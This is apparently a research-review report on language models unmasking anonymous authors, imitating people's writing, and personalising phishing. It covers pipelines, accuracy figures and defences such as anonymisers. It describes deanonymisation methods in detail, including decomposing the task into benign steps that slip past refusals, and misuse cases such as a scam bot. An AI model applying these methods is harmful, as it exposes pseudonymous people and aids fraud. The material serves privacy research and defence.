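A fairer test of the two theories for chatbots would first measure what style people expect. Researchers could then give the same arguments to three groups. The first group would read them in the style people expect, the second in a style they would like better, and the third in each reader's own style. The researchers could then measure both what people decide and whom they trust.

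## Naming anonymous authors with language models, 2026

A model that has read enough of Sam's writing to tailor a message to him may also be able to identify him when he posts under another name. At the end of 2024, the best model in Wen and colleagues' tests did poorly at telling whether two newspaper articles on different subjects had the same author. Two years later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could often name the author of a single unsigned text without searching the web or choosing from a list. It was good at identifying people who had published a lot, but almost never identified people it had no information about.

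### Searching the web for the person behind an account

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used an agent, a language model that can search the web and choose what to look up next, to identify anonymous authors. So that they could check its answers, they tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's activity on the site and removed names, links and usernames. The agent then tried to work out who the person was.

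It correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, a precision of 90%. In nearly all the other cases it gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify than these. The owners had linked these accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to hide other details, and the summaries kept facts such as where they had worked or studied and whom they knew.

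Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on people who hadn't identified themselves. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some details removed to protect their privacy. The agent investigated 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and named 11 of them. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged that nine were right. The other two didn't fit everything in the interviews. Without confirmation from the scientists, the number of correct names is uncertain.

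### Matching accounts in four stages

When an agent searches the web, it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a separate system that matches people between two fixed collections of accounts. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model turns each person's posts into a summary of details that could identify them, such as their job, interests and writing habits.
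2. **Search.** Another model converts each summary into an embedding, and the program finds the candidates with the most similar embeddings.
3. **Reason.** A language model compares the leading candidates, of which there are between 15 and 100, and picks the most likely match.
4. **Calibrate.** The system estimates how likely each match is to be right, and reports only those above a chosen threshold.

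In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues tested whether the system could match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They compared it with an older method, which Narayanan and Shmatikov had used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film ratings. The table shows the share of the 987 people each method found at 90% and 99% precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
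|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning helped most when wrong names had to be rare. An embedding search can find people with similar careers, but a language model can also detect when two summaries contradict each other or share an unusual detail.

Most of the useful clues were facts rather than style. A LinkedIn page mostly lists jobs and qualifications, so it reveals little about how its owner writes comments. In another test, the system matched Reddit users across different film forums using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. If Priya wanted to hide from this system, not mentioning her employer and favourite films would help much more than correcting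 her punctuation.

### When most accounts have no match

In these tests, the system's recall reached 68% at 90% precision. But every person tested had a match, whereas an investigator searching a real forum would usually have records on only a few of its users.

Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 accounts, and only 100 of them have a true match in the investigator's records. With 68% recall, the system correctly identifies 68 accounts. Suppose it also raises a false alarm for 0.5% of the other 9,900 accounts, which is about 50. Then

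$$\text{precision} = \frac{68}{68 + 49.5} \approx 58\%.$$

About four in ten of the names would be wrong, even though the system correctly gave no answer for 99.5% of the accounts without a match.

The example is slightly generous, because the system can also give the wrong name to someone who does have a match. Lermen and colleagues include both kinds of mistake in their formula. If $\pi$ is the share of accounts with a match, $R$ is recall, $W$ is the share of matchable accounts that get a wrong name, and $F$ is the false alarm rate for the rest, then

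$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + \pi W + (1-\pi)F}.$$

If a system has 68% recall and 90% precision when everyone has a match, it must give a wrong name to about 7.6% of people. In the example, that adds between seven and eight mistakes and lowers precision to about 54%.

Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about the system's accuracy in such conditions. They calculate that, even without its most elaborate calibration method, it could find 9% of the people who had a match at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had one. But that precision would require no more than about one false alarm per million accounts, and they tested only 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if none of those had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, which would make precision about 1.5%.

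A list with many wrong names can still be dangerous to the people on it. In the worked example, the investigator would have to check about 118 accounts by hand instead of 10,000.

### Using style to match texts

Other researchers have focused on writing style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents SALA, a method that combines traditional stylometry with a language model. A program measures features of two texts, such as average sentence length, the number of distinct words and the amount of punctuation. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then uses these figures and a description of each text's tone and style to estimate how likely it is that the same person wrote both.

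The test of SALA used English-language news articles, half by a target journalist and half by others. Given 500 earlier articles by the target, SALA achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.827 out of 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.681 without the measurements, and a comparison of embeddings scored 0.5. SALA's score fell to 0.363 when it had to distinguish ten target journalists from one another as well as from everyone else.

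It did much worse when it had to find the candidates itself. Its first choice was right 7.8% of the time when it used a database of journalists' earlier articles, and it was never right when it used web search instead.

SALA may rely less on style than it appears to. The number of distinct words rises with the length of an article, so the method may partly identify journalists by how long their articles tend to be. Editors also change journalists' wording to fit a publication's house style, which could help SALA distinguish between two newspapers but reveal little about the individual writers.

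*De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), by two other researchers named Zhang, describes a program for matching an anonymous text against too many others to compare at once. The program uses an embedding search to remove the least similar texts, then divides the rest into random groups. A language model picks the text in each group that most resembles the anonymous one, and the chosen texts go into new groups.

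For example, with groups of ten, 10,000 texts would shrink to 1,000, then 100, then 10, then one. If the right text had a 90% chance of winning each round, its chance of winning all four would be

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%.$$

The program therefore runs several tournaments with different groups and combines the results by voting, so that one unlucky comparison doesn't eliminate the right text for good.

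In tests on anonymised reviews, the method found texts by the same author among tens of thousands with accuracy well above chance. It was also more accurate than earlier methods on Enron emails and blog posts. But some of the matches between reviews may have come from shared topics rather than style.

### One text, with no search and no candidates

All these methods need other writing, or other information about a person, to compare with the anonymous text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested whether a model could identify an author using only the text and what it had learned in training. They gave it a single text and asked it to name the author, list its evidence and rate its confidence. It had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates.

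The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Reviewers at such conferences don't sign their reviews so that they can criticise papers freely. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so a model couldn't have memorised who wrote each one. Hal Daumé III, a member of the research team, had helped run the conference and did this part of the study alone so that his colleagues would not see the reviews.

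Desai and colleagues also collected private reviews from six researchers and four sets of public texts published after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The table shows how often two of the models named the right author. For research papers, naming any co-author counted as correct.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
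| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% |
| Research papers about language and computing | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |
| Public reviews for scientific journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |

Fable 5.2 had far less information than Narayanan and colleagues' 2012 program, which identified the correct author 20% of the time, though the two experiments used different kinds of writers.

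The ICML figure is a share of reviews, so someone who wrote five reviews counts five times. An attacker could do better than 55.5%, because the conference publishes a list of its reviewers. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for about nine in ten of the reviews it could have got right.

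Machine learning researchers are particularly exposed because they publish many papers under their own names, often on narrow subjects, and much of that writing is free to read online. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 78% of the public reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, where reviewers tend to be prominent, but for only about a fifth of all the public journal reviews.

On Reddit, Fable 5.2 had to give the exact username. It identified 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts or comments in the same forum over a year, 13% by those with 1 to 50, and 2% by those with none. Results also varied by forum, from 79% in one about the programming language C++ to 13% in one about anthropology. It named 26% of the users at least once, which is lower than the share of comments it identified because active users wrote more of the comments.

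Identifying an author's username can be harmful even when it is not a real name. It can connect a comment from a throwaway account, or a passage copied from a private message, to years of posts that reveal where someone lives and works. An agent like the one Lermen and colleagues built could then look for the person.

### Who is recognisable

Desai and colleagues separately asked the models to rate their familiarity with each person's name or username from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its success better than users' post counts did. In a random pair of one account it identified and one it missed, the identified account would have the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and more posts 78% of the time.

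The likely explanation is that familiar people's writing appeared more often in the training data. Desai and colleagues couldn't check this directly, because AI companies don't publish that data. Fame had a similar effect on recognition of fiction. Fable 5.2 recognised every story by an author with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of stories by authors without a profile there.

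Fable 5.2 also did better on longer texts. It identified the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though some of that difference could be because better-known authors wrote longer stories. Every Reddit comment in the test had at least 200 words, five times as many as Priya's email to Sam. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could recognise who wrote a short work email, especially if the writer has never published anything.

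Whether a model can recognise someone depends partly on how much it reasons before answering. For 19 Reddit accounts that were only a little familiar to Fable 5.2, raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its accuracy from 8% to 44%. It identified very familiar accounts about 90% of the time at any setting. For accounts it rated as unfamiliar, accuracy was zero at every setting except the highest, where it was 8%.

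### How far to trust a model's confidence

Someone trying to unmask an anonymous writer usually has no answer key, so it matters whether the model can tell when it is right. Desai and colleagues compared the models' stated confidence with their accuracy on all the public texts:

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy when confidence was 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | 86.6% |
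| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8% | 5.4% | 7.4% |

Fable 5.2 was underconfident. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and most of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of at least 80%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was usually wrong even when it gave a high confidence, so a confidence figure means little unless the user knows how reliable that model is.

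Even Fable 5.2's figures depend on who wrote the texts. On the public texts, about 3% of all its answers were wrong but given with at least 25% confidence. On a forum where it could confidently identify only 1% of the writers, the same rate of mistakes would produce about three wrong names for every right one. It might make fewer such mistakes there, because it might be less confident about unfamiliar people, but the 87% figure would still need checking before being applied to a different group of writers.

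Fable 5.2 was also much more likely to be correct when it gave the same answer every time it was asked. It did so in all five attempts for 404 of 1,240 Reddit comments, and 310 of those answers were right. For the other 94, it either gave the same wrong username all five times or failed to name one each time.

### Style or subject matter

A model might identify a paper's author by linking its topic to researchers who work on it, without using anything about the writing. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers that the AI detector Pangram had classed as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each paper and asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher each time. At least one of the names was a co-author for 12% of the papers when the model was given only five keywords about the topic, 53% when it was given the title and abstract, and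 76% when it was given the full text.

Knowing the general topic was not enough. The increase from 53% with the abstract to 76% with the full text should not all be credited to style, because the full text also contains the methods, the data and the authors' references to earlier work, often their own. The abstract also carries some style. The questions differed too, because Opus 5.5 had to say who worked on the problem in the first two conditions and who wrote the paper in the third. The increase amounts to only eight of the 34 papers.

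For public reviews, the subject of the paper under review revealed much less about the reviewer's identity. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time from that paper's title and abstract, compared with 28% from the review itself. Many researchers could plausibly review any one paper, so the model needed clues from the review. Sometimes the clue was obvious, such as a citation of the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of reviews with such a citation and 17% of the others.

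In their explanations, the models cited both content and style. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new story in *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates, citing sentences without subjects, sentences that began with "For", and the story's menacing theme. On the ICML reviews, it was right more often when its explanations mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, and wrong more often when they focused on the review's layout. These explanations are only indirect evidence, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

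### Hiding from a language model

Desai and colleagues also tested AI paraphrasing as a defence. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style harder to identify without changing the meaning. They made two versions of each text and averaged the results. Opus 5.5's accuracy changed as follows:

| Texts | Original | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
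| Public reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

The large drop for private reviews suggests that wording had revealed much about who wrote them, though these reviews came from only six people. Papers keep their methods and citations when someone rewords them, and stories keep their plots and themes. Rewriting protected famous authors least. Opus 5.5 recognised 32 of 34 stories by authors very familiar to it, and 27 or 28 after rewriting. Desai and colleagues didn't test this defence against Fable 5.2, which would probably have identified more of the rewritten texts.

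Having AI write the whole text may hide an author better. Pangram classed about half of the public reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of those, compared with 45% of the reviews that Pangram classed as human-written. But reviewers who have AI write their reviews may be less well known, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Using AI this way might also break the journal's rules.

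Zhang and Zhang tried a more targeted defence against SALA, in which the system chose what to change based on its own explanation of what made an author recognisable. Ordinary paraphrasing reduced SALA's F1 score for a single target from 0.827 to 0.762, while targeted rewriting reduced it to 0.561, close to guessing. When SALA had to find the author itself, the right name was among its first three choices 15.6% of the time for original articles, 3.5% after paraphrasing and 1.2% after targeted rewriting. However, the same system chose the changes and then tried to identify the author, so a different system might detect habits that the rewriting left unchanged.

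Developers could also train their models to refuse to name anonymous authors. Models rarely refuse now. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused fewer than 2% of the requests that Desai and colleagues sent through APIs, the interfaces that programmers use to connect software to a model, and the other models refused even less often. Refusals can be more common, though. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. When Fable 5.2 did refuse, the reason it gave most often was the harm of accusing the wrong person, not the author's privacy.

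Refusals would do less to stop a system like the four-stage pipeline, because summarising posts, searching a collection and comparing two profiles are all ordinary uses of a language model. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably detect when someone combines these steps to unmask a person. They suggest that websites could help by limiting bulk downloads of users' posts. Deleting old posts can keep them out of future collections, but it won't remove what existing models have already learned.

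### AI anonymisers

Since 2025, researchers have built AI anonymisers to catch clues that older tools often miss, such as the mention of a "hook turn" that let GPT-4 place a writer in Melbourne. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) and *GRASP* (2026) both describe an approach in which one language model acts as an attacker and guesses private facts about the writer. Another edits the text to remove the clues behind those guesses, and the two repeat the process.

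Each edit can damage the text. *AgentStealth* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between privacy and usefulness, with an adjustable weight for each. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) argues that no single strategy suits every case because, for example, a medical record must keep precise clinical terms that another text could lose. According to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), earlier attacker-and-editor systems tended to ruin the text when they ran on small models. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to keep a draft on their own computer.

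*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adds a different kind of protection, a piece of text chosen to make an attacker's model refuse to answer. With openly available models, the full system, which also rewrites the text, cut the accuracy of guesses about private facts from around 50% to below 5%. With closed models, the researchers could use only the rewriting. The added text does not protect against a human reader or an attacker who removes it.

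Most of these systems are designed to hide facts such as someone's age or location, but the remaining text can still reveal who wrote it. An anonymiser could delete Priya's employer and leave "thats" and "Cheers" in place. The usual tests may encourage this. *AgentStealth* measures usefulness partly by how much of the original wording survives, and stylometry programs use that wording to identify the writer. Newer work such as *I Am No One* (2026), on style-aware paraphrasing, and *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) addresses authorship directly. Fable 5.2 can use either facts or style, so someone hiding from it would have to disguise both.

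### Imitating someone from a username

A model that can recognise a person's writing may also be able to imitate it. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, giving it only the username and forum name. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment. The table shows how many accounts it named from at least one of the two imitations, grouped by whether it had called the account familiar and whether it had identified the person from real comments.

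| | Identified from real comments | Not identified from real comments |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | 74 of 166 (45%) | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| **Unfamiliar** | 5 of 31 (16%) | 0 of 149 (0%) |

Unlike the models in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment, Opus 5.5 had no writing samples, but its imitations also faced a more lenient test than LUAR. The same model wrote and identified the imitations, so it could have recognised its own caricature of a person. It might also have relied on favourite subjects instead of style, and no human readers took part. Still, Opus 5.5 did far better with familiar people whose real comments it had recognised than with other familiar people, so its imitations were probably based at least partly on how those people actually write.

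## Impersonation and tailored fraud, 2023 to 2026

Someone who imitates Dana to defraud Sam has to convince a reader who knows her. Sam has read hundreds of her emails and can compare a new one with what he remembers, probably without noticing. An email that says "NEW bank details attached. Pay the supplier today" would sound like Dana, but "I hope this message finds you well" might make Sam look twice at the sender's address.

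The style also has to fit the relationship. Dana may be curt with Sam and gracious with clients, so an imitation based on her letters to clients could sound wrong to him. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the same request seemed routine from an expected person in a suitable tone, but suspicious when the sender or wording didn't suit the relationship. A bank's message is easier to fake because Sam knows only roughly how banks write, and a language model has learned that much from its training.

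People imitated each other's writing long before language models existed. In several murder cases besides Jenny Nicholl's, the killer sent messages as the victim. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes one in which Jamie Starbuck killed his wife, Debbie, and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists later found that he put them in different grammatical positions.

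### Europol's warning and the recorded cases

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Union's police agency warned that criminals could use language models to copy the style of particular people and win their victims' trust. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) was a forecast based on workshops in which the agency's experts explored how criminals might misuse the program.

Europol also warned that ChatGPT could help someone with only basic English write phishing messages, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. Spelling and grammar mistakes had often given these messages away, and ChatGPT could remove those mistakes. Removing them requires no sample of anyone's writing, so evidence that criminals use AI to write phishing emails isn't evidence that they copy a person's style.

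The best official figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Its most relevant category is business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment.

| Type of crime in 2025 | Complaints | Complaints that mentioned AI | Losses | Losses in complaints that mentioned AI |
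|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million (1.0%) |
| Romance and similar confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19.0 million (2.0%) |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.65 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |

These figures are almost certainly too low. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, analysts counted a complaint as AI-related only if the person who filed it mentioned AI. Someone who receives a fluent email usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. The average loss from business email compromise was about $224,000 when the complaint mentioned AI and $123,000 overall. That doesn't show that AI makes the fraud more profitable, because a few large thefts could account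 for the difference, and companies that lose more may investigate more thoroughly and so be more likely to discover that AI was used.

The FBI says chat programs can quickly produce official-sounding emails that mimic a chief executive. But its figures for business email compromise involving AI don't separate written messages from cloned voices. They also don't separate emails that imitate a particular executive's style from those that merely sound like an executive.

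AI companies can sometimes see what criminals ask their models to do. The fraud cases that Anthropic (2025) published in August included profiling victims from stolen data, creating false identities and running a romance scam bot. According to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and helped non-native English speakers write warm, flattering messages to victims in the United States, Japan and South Korea. Writing such messages doesn't require imitating anyone the victim knows.

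Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later case in which a Russian-speaking espionage group used AI to set up and send phishing emails. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and took over WhatsApp accounts to export private conversations. An imitator could learn from a stolen mailbox how its owner writes to each contact and what they have been discussing. But Anthropic presents the thefts as espionage, and its account doesn't describe the group writing in a victim's style.

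None of these is a confirmed case of a criminal using AI to copy a particular person's writing. To confirm one, investigators would need evidence such as samples of the person's writing in the criminal's prompts, which victims who file complaints rarely see. Such imitation may therefore be more common than the record shows. Criminals may also have little need for it, since they were already stealing billions of dollars a year through business email compromise without any clear sign that writing style mattered.

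### Emails based on Instagram posts

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (May 2026), Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh had language models write spear-phishing emails, which are aimed at a particular person, based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. The emails drew on the target's interests, relationships and recent events. They were also meant to reflect the target's own style, which this report calls convergence, rather than imitate someone the target knows.

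The researchers didn't send any of the emails to the targets. Instead, they recruited 70 Americans online and divided them into two groups. Each person saw screenshots of five emails, of which two were ordinary messages from Enron. For one group, the other three were AI-written phishing emails, and for the other group they were real phishing emails from an industry database. Participants rated how suspicious each email seemed from 1 to 5:

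| Group | Phishing emails | Ordinary emails |
|---|---|---|
| Saw AI-written phishing | 2.75 | 3.11 |
| Saw real phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 |

People found the AI-written emails much less suspicious than the real phishing emails, and slightly less suspicious than the genuine Enron emails. The comparison with real phishing probably overstates the AI's advantage, because those emails came from a database of reported attacks. Somebody had already recognised them as fraudulent, and the most convincing attacks may never have been reported.

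Among the 35 AI-written emails, those rated more personalised were also rated less suspicious (correlation −0.49). With so few emails, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.7. Nor does the correlation show that personalisation lowered suspicion, because the same people gave both ratings and a good general impression of an email could have improved both. The kind of scam also mattered, as the most suspicious emails were mainly false security alerts, romantic approaches and offers of a reward for information, which are harder to personalise naturally than a follow-up to something the target has posted.

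The participants were also judging emails meant for other people. They could see that an email mentioned a birthday but couldn't tell whether the birthday was real. The screenshots also left out personal identifiers. The target would have known at once if a detail was wrong, but might also have found a correct detail far more persuasive.

### Four levels of workplace detail

Francia and colleagues avoided that problem in September 2026 by showing people emails about their own jobs. They asked 180 American workers for details about their work, which GPT-4o used to write eight simulated phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of personalization. The first used only the workplace, the second added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker's first name and a shared project.

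Across 1,436 ratings, an email's convincingness rose by an average of 2.4 points out of 100 with each level, or about seven points from the lowest level to the highest. The odds that people said they would open the link rose by 28% per level. If 20% of people had said so at the first level, for example, odds of 0.25, the share at the fourth would be

$$\frac{0.25 \times 1.28^3}{1 + 0.25 \times 1.28^3} \approx 34\%.$$

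Extra detail made emails more convincing when it matched the recipient's role and routine, but people became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the request came through a channel their workplace wouldn't use. Emails from a named person who mentioned a coworker did better than emails from a department. Francia and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory because GPT-4o chose each email's sender, so the two kinds of email may have differed in other ways.

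Everyone in this experiment knew that the emails were simulated phishing. Participants risked nothing by saying in a survey that they would click, and people with a full inbox may click without thinking. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which details make an email believable than of how many people a real attack would deceive.

### How much is style, and how much is facts

Neither experiment shows how much a familiar style adds. Francia and colleagues gave GPT-4o no samples of anyone's writing, so their results concern the use of facts about people's work. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues combined personal facts with the target's style and did not test either alone.

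The researchers compared nearly 18,000 AI-written emails with about 3,900 real phishing emails, using language models as judges. The judges found personalisation in 75% to 92% of the AI-written emails, depending on the model, and in 8.6% of the real ones. The researchers concluded that the AI's advantage came mainly from the models' information about the targets rather than from fluent writing. That is plausible, but fluency may matter more than they suggest. The judges rated almost all the AI-written emails as natural English, compared with 51% of the real ones, and naturalness was also one of the two largest differences in the human ratings.

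Earlier evidence also suggests that personal facts matter more than style. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite research in which information about people's social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. In Rahman and colleagues' investment experiment, personal facts had a reliable effect and style didn't, but the style was fitted to the reader's personality rather than copied from someone they knew. Copying a manager's phrasing could work differently, because it would suggest that the manager sent the message.

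Researchers could measure the effect of imitating a colleague's style by sending people the same request in that colleague's name, written in the colleague's usual style for half of them and in a neutral style for the rest. Participants would have to know the colleague and believe the message might be real. This deception could harm both the participants and the colleague, which may be why these experiments used surveys.

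### Whether verification systems catch imitations

A company could also use a program to compare a suspicious email with Dana's real ones. Zeng and Nini tested whether imitations would pass six such authorship verification methods, including LUAR and one that Nini had helped develop. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite texts in the style of people whose emails, text messages or tweets they had collected. Their instructions ranged from one sentence to a multi-stage procedure.

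The imitations mostly failed, as nearly all the average likelihood ratios favoured a different author. The elaborate instructions gave no consistent advantage over the simple ones. The methods rejected imitated tweets most confidently and imitated emails least confidently. One method, AdHominem, often gave results close to neutral.

GPT-4o seems to have failed partly because it varied its words too much. Its imitations were less repetitive than the people's own writing in all three kinds of text, much as Gupta and Ishihara found with most of their models. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR and a similar system may therefore have been detecting AI text in general, as well as the absence of the target's habits.

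Rejecting AI imitations well doesn't mean that a method is accurate in general. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for real emails by other people. Since no rate can exceed 100%, its rate for the real emails can't have been more than

$$\frac{100\%}{1.69} \approx 59\%.$$

LUAR must therefore have wrongly accepted at least 41% of the real emails that other people wrote. A colleague writing a fraudulent email by hand might have had a better chance of passing as Dana than GPT-4o did.

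Other researchers have had more success in fooling a verifier. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) used openly available models to imitate five prolific writers of fan fiction. They counted an attack as successful if the verifier had correctly classified two texts as being by different people and then changed its answer. The highest success rate was 78%, for one author. In the initial experiments, success rates ranged from 11% to 77%, depending on the author and method.

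Differences in the strength of the attacks may not explain the gap between these results, because the studies also differed in other ways. Alperin and colleagues attacked a single verifier, which the other team didn't test, and fan fiction may be easier or harder to imitate than email. Both teams used models that are now old. The results suggest that verification catches many simple imitations, but that a pass doesn't prove who wrote a text.

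Fraudulent emails are also often very short. A request to pay a supplier might have only a dozen words, which is too few to measure most writing habits. For the tweets, by contrast, Zeng and Nini gave each method about 500 tokens of disputed text and 2,000 tokens of the person's known writing.

### Using an imitation to blame someone

An imitator may want to harm the supposed author instead of the reader. Someone could write a racist message in Dana's style and send it to her employer, or post a threat that seems to come from her. In 2012, Brennan and colleagues had volunteers copy Cormac McCarthy's style and described imitation as a way to frame another person. Gupta and Ishihara note that people could face public criticism for things they never wrote. The criticism can come long before anyone analyses the text.

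Imitation also weakens the likelihood ratio as evidence. In the earlier example of a threatening message, the spellings appeared in half of the suspect's messages but in so few of other people's that the ratio was 1,000. That assumes that the other people were writing normally. If the real alternative is someone who is copying the suspect and would reproduce the spellings in 40% of attempts, the ratio becomes

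$$\frac{0.5}{0.4} = 1.25.$$

The same spellings now barely count against the suspect. A court would have to consider how likely it is that someone imitated the suspect, which depends on who had a motive and access to the suspect's writing. Someone who did write a threat can also claim that a language model wrote it.

Analysts may still find signs of imitation. An imitator may copy an obvious habit but use it differently, as Starbuck did. An imitator may also copy sentences, as Gupta and Ishihara found in Gemini's reviews. If a disputed message contains several sentences from someone's public posts, an analyst should consider whether another person assembled it from those posts.

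### Checks outside the text

Sam can phone Dana on a number he already has and ask whether she sent the request, which works however well the email imitates her. He needs to make the call himself rather than rely on an incoming one, because criminals also use cloned voices to ask for payments, as the FBI points out. Calling her works even if the email is only five words long, and Sam doesn't need any samples of her writing.

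Dana could also sign her messages digitally. Her software uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and Sam's software checks the code with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the secret key signed the message and nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show who chose the words, because Dana could sign an email that an assistant or a language model wrote for her.

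Signatures can't protect Sam if a criminal has stolen Dana's key or taken control of a computer that signs her email automatically. Even without the key, someone who has broken into her account can send messages from her real address and read everything she has written to Sam. An odd phrase might then be one of the few warning signs in the email itself, but a phone call to Dana would still expose the fraud.

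These checks are less useful to someone framed by an imitator. Most people don't sign their messages, so a missing signature wouldn't show that Dana didn't write the message. She would need other records, such as which account and device sent it, and a screenshot of an anonymous post may not be enough to identify the account or device.

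## The debate over privacy and manipulation, 2004 to 2026

Many uses of a style profile involve no theft or false statements. A firm can link a pseudonymous post to its writer using only public pages, and a sales program can copy a customer's phrasing while describing the product accurately. Whether such practices wrong anyone depends partly on what privacy and manipulation are.

### Contextual integrity

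In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) proposed that people keep their privacy as long as information about them moves in ways that fit the norms of its context, even if many others know it. Medicine, education and friendship, for example, each have their own norms about who may pass on what to whom. By this standard, Priya can post on a public forum without giving up her privacy, which would be impossible if privacy meant secrecy.

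Suppose Priya writes about burnout on a public forum under a pseudonym. A firm that vets job applicants copies her posts, builds a style profile from them, and compares it with applicants' cover letters. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information with five parameters:

| Parameter | Priya's post | The style profile |
|---|---|---|
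| Subject | Priya | Priya |
| Sender | Priya | The vetting firm |
| Recipient | People who read the forum | Employers |
| Type of information | Her experience of burnout | Her writing habits and, through them, her name |
| Transmission principle (the condition on which information passes) | She chooses to post | The firm copies her posts without telling her |

Only the subject, Priya, stays the same. Forum members can read one another's posts, but Priya never sees the firm. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in public places. A passer-by can usually see who is looking at them, but not who is watching through a camera. Nissenbaum has also grown more receptive to a sixth parameter, proposed by her collaborator Anupam Datta, for how someone uses the information. It would cover a forum owner who already holds Priya's posts and then starts to profile her.

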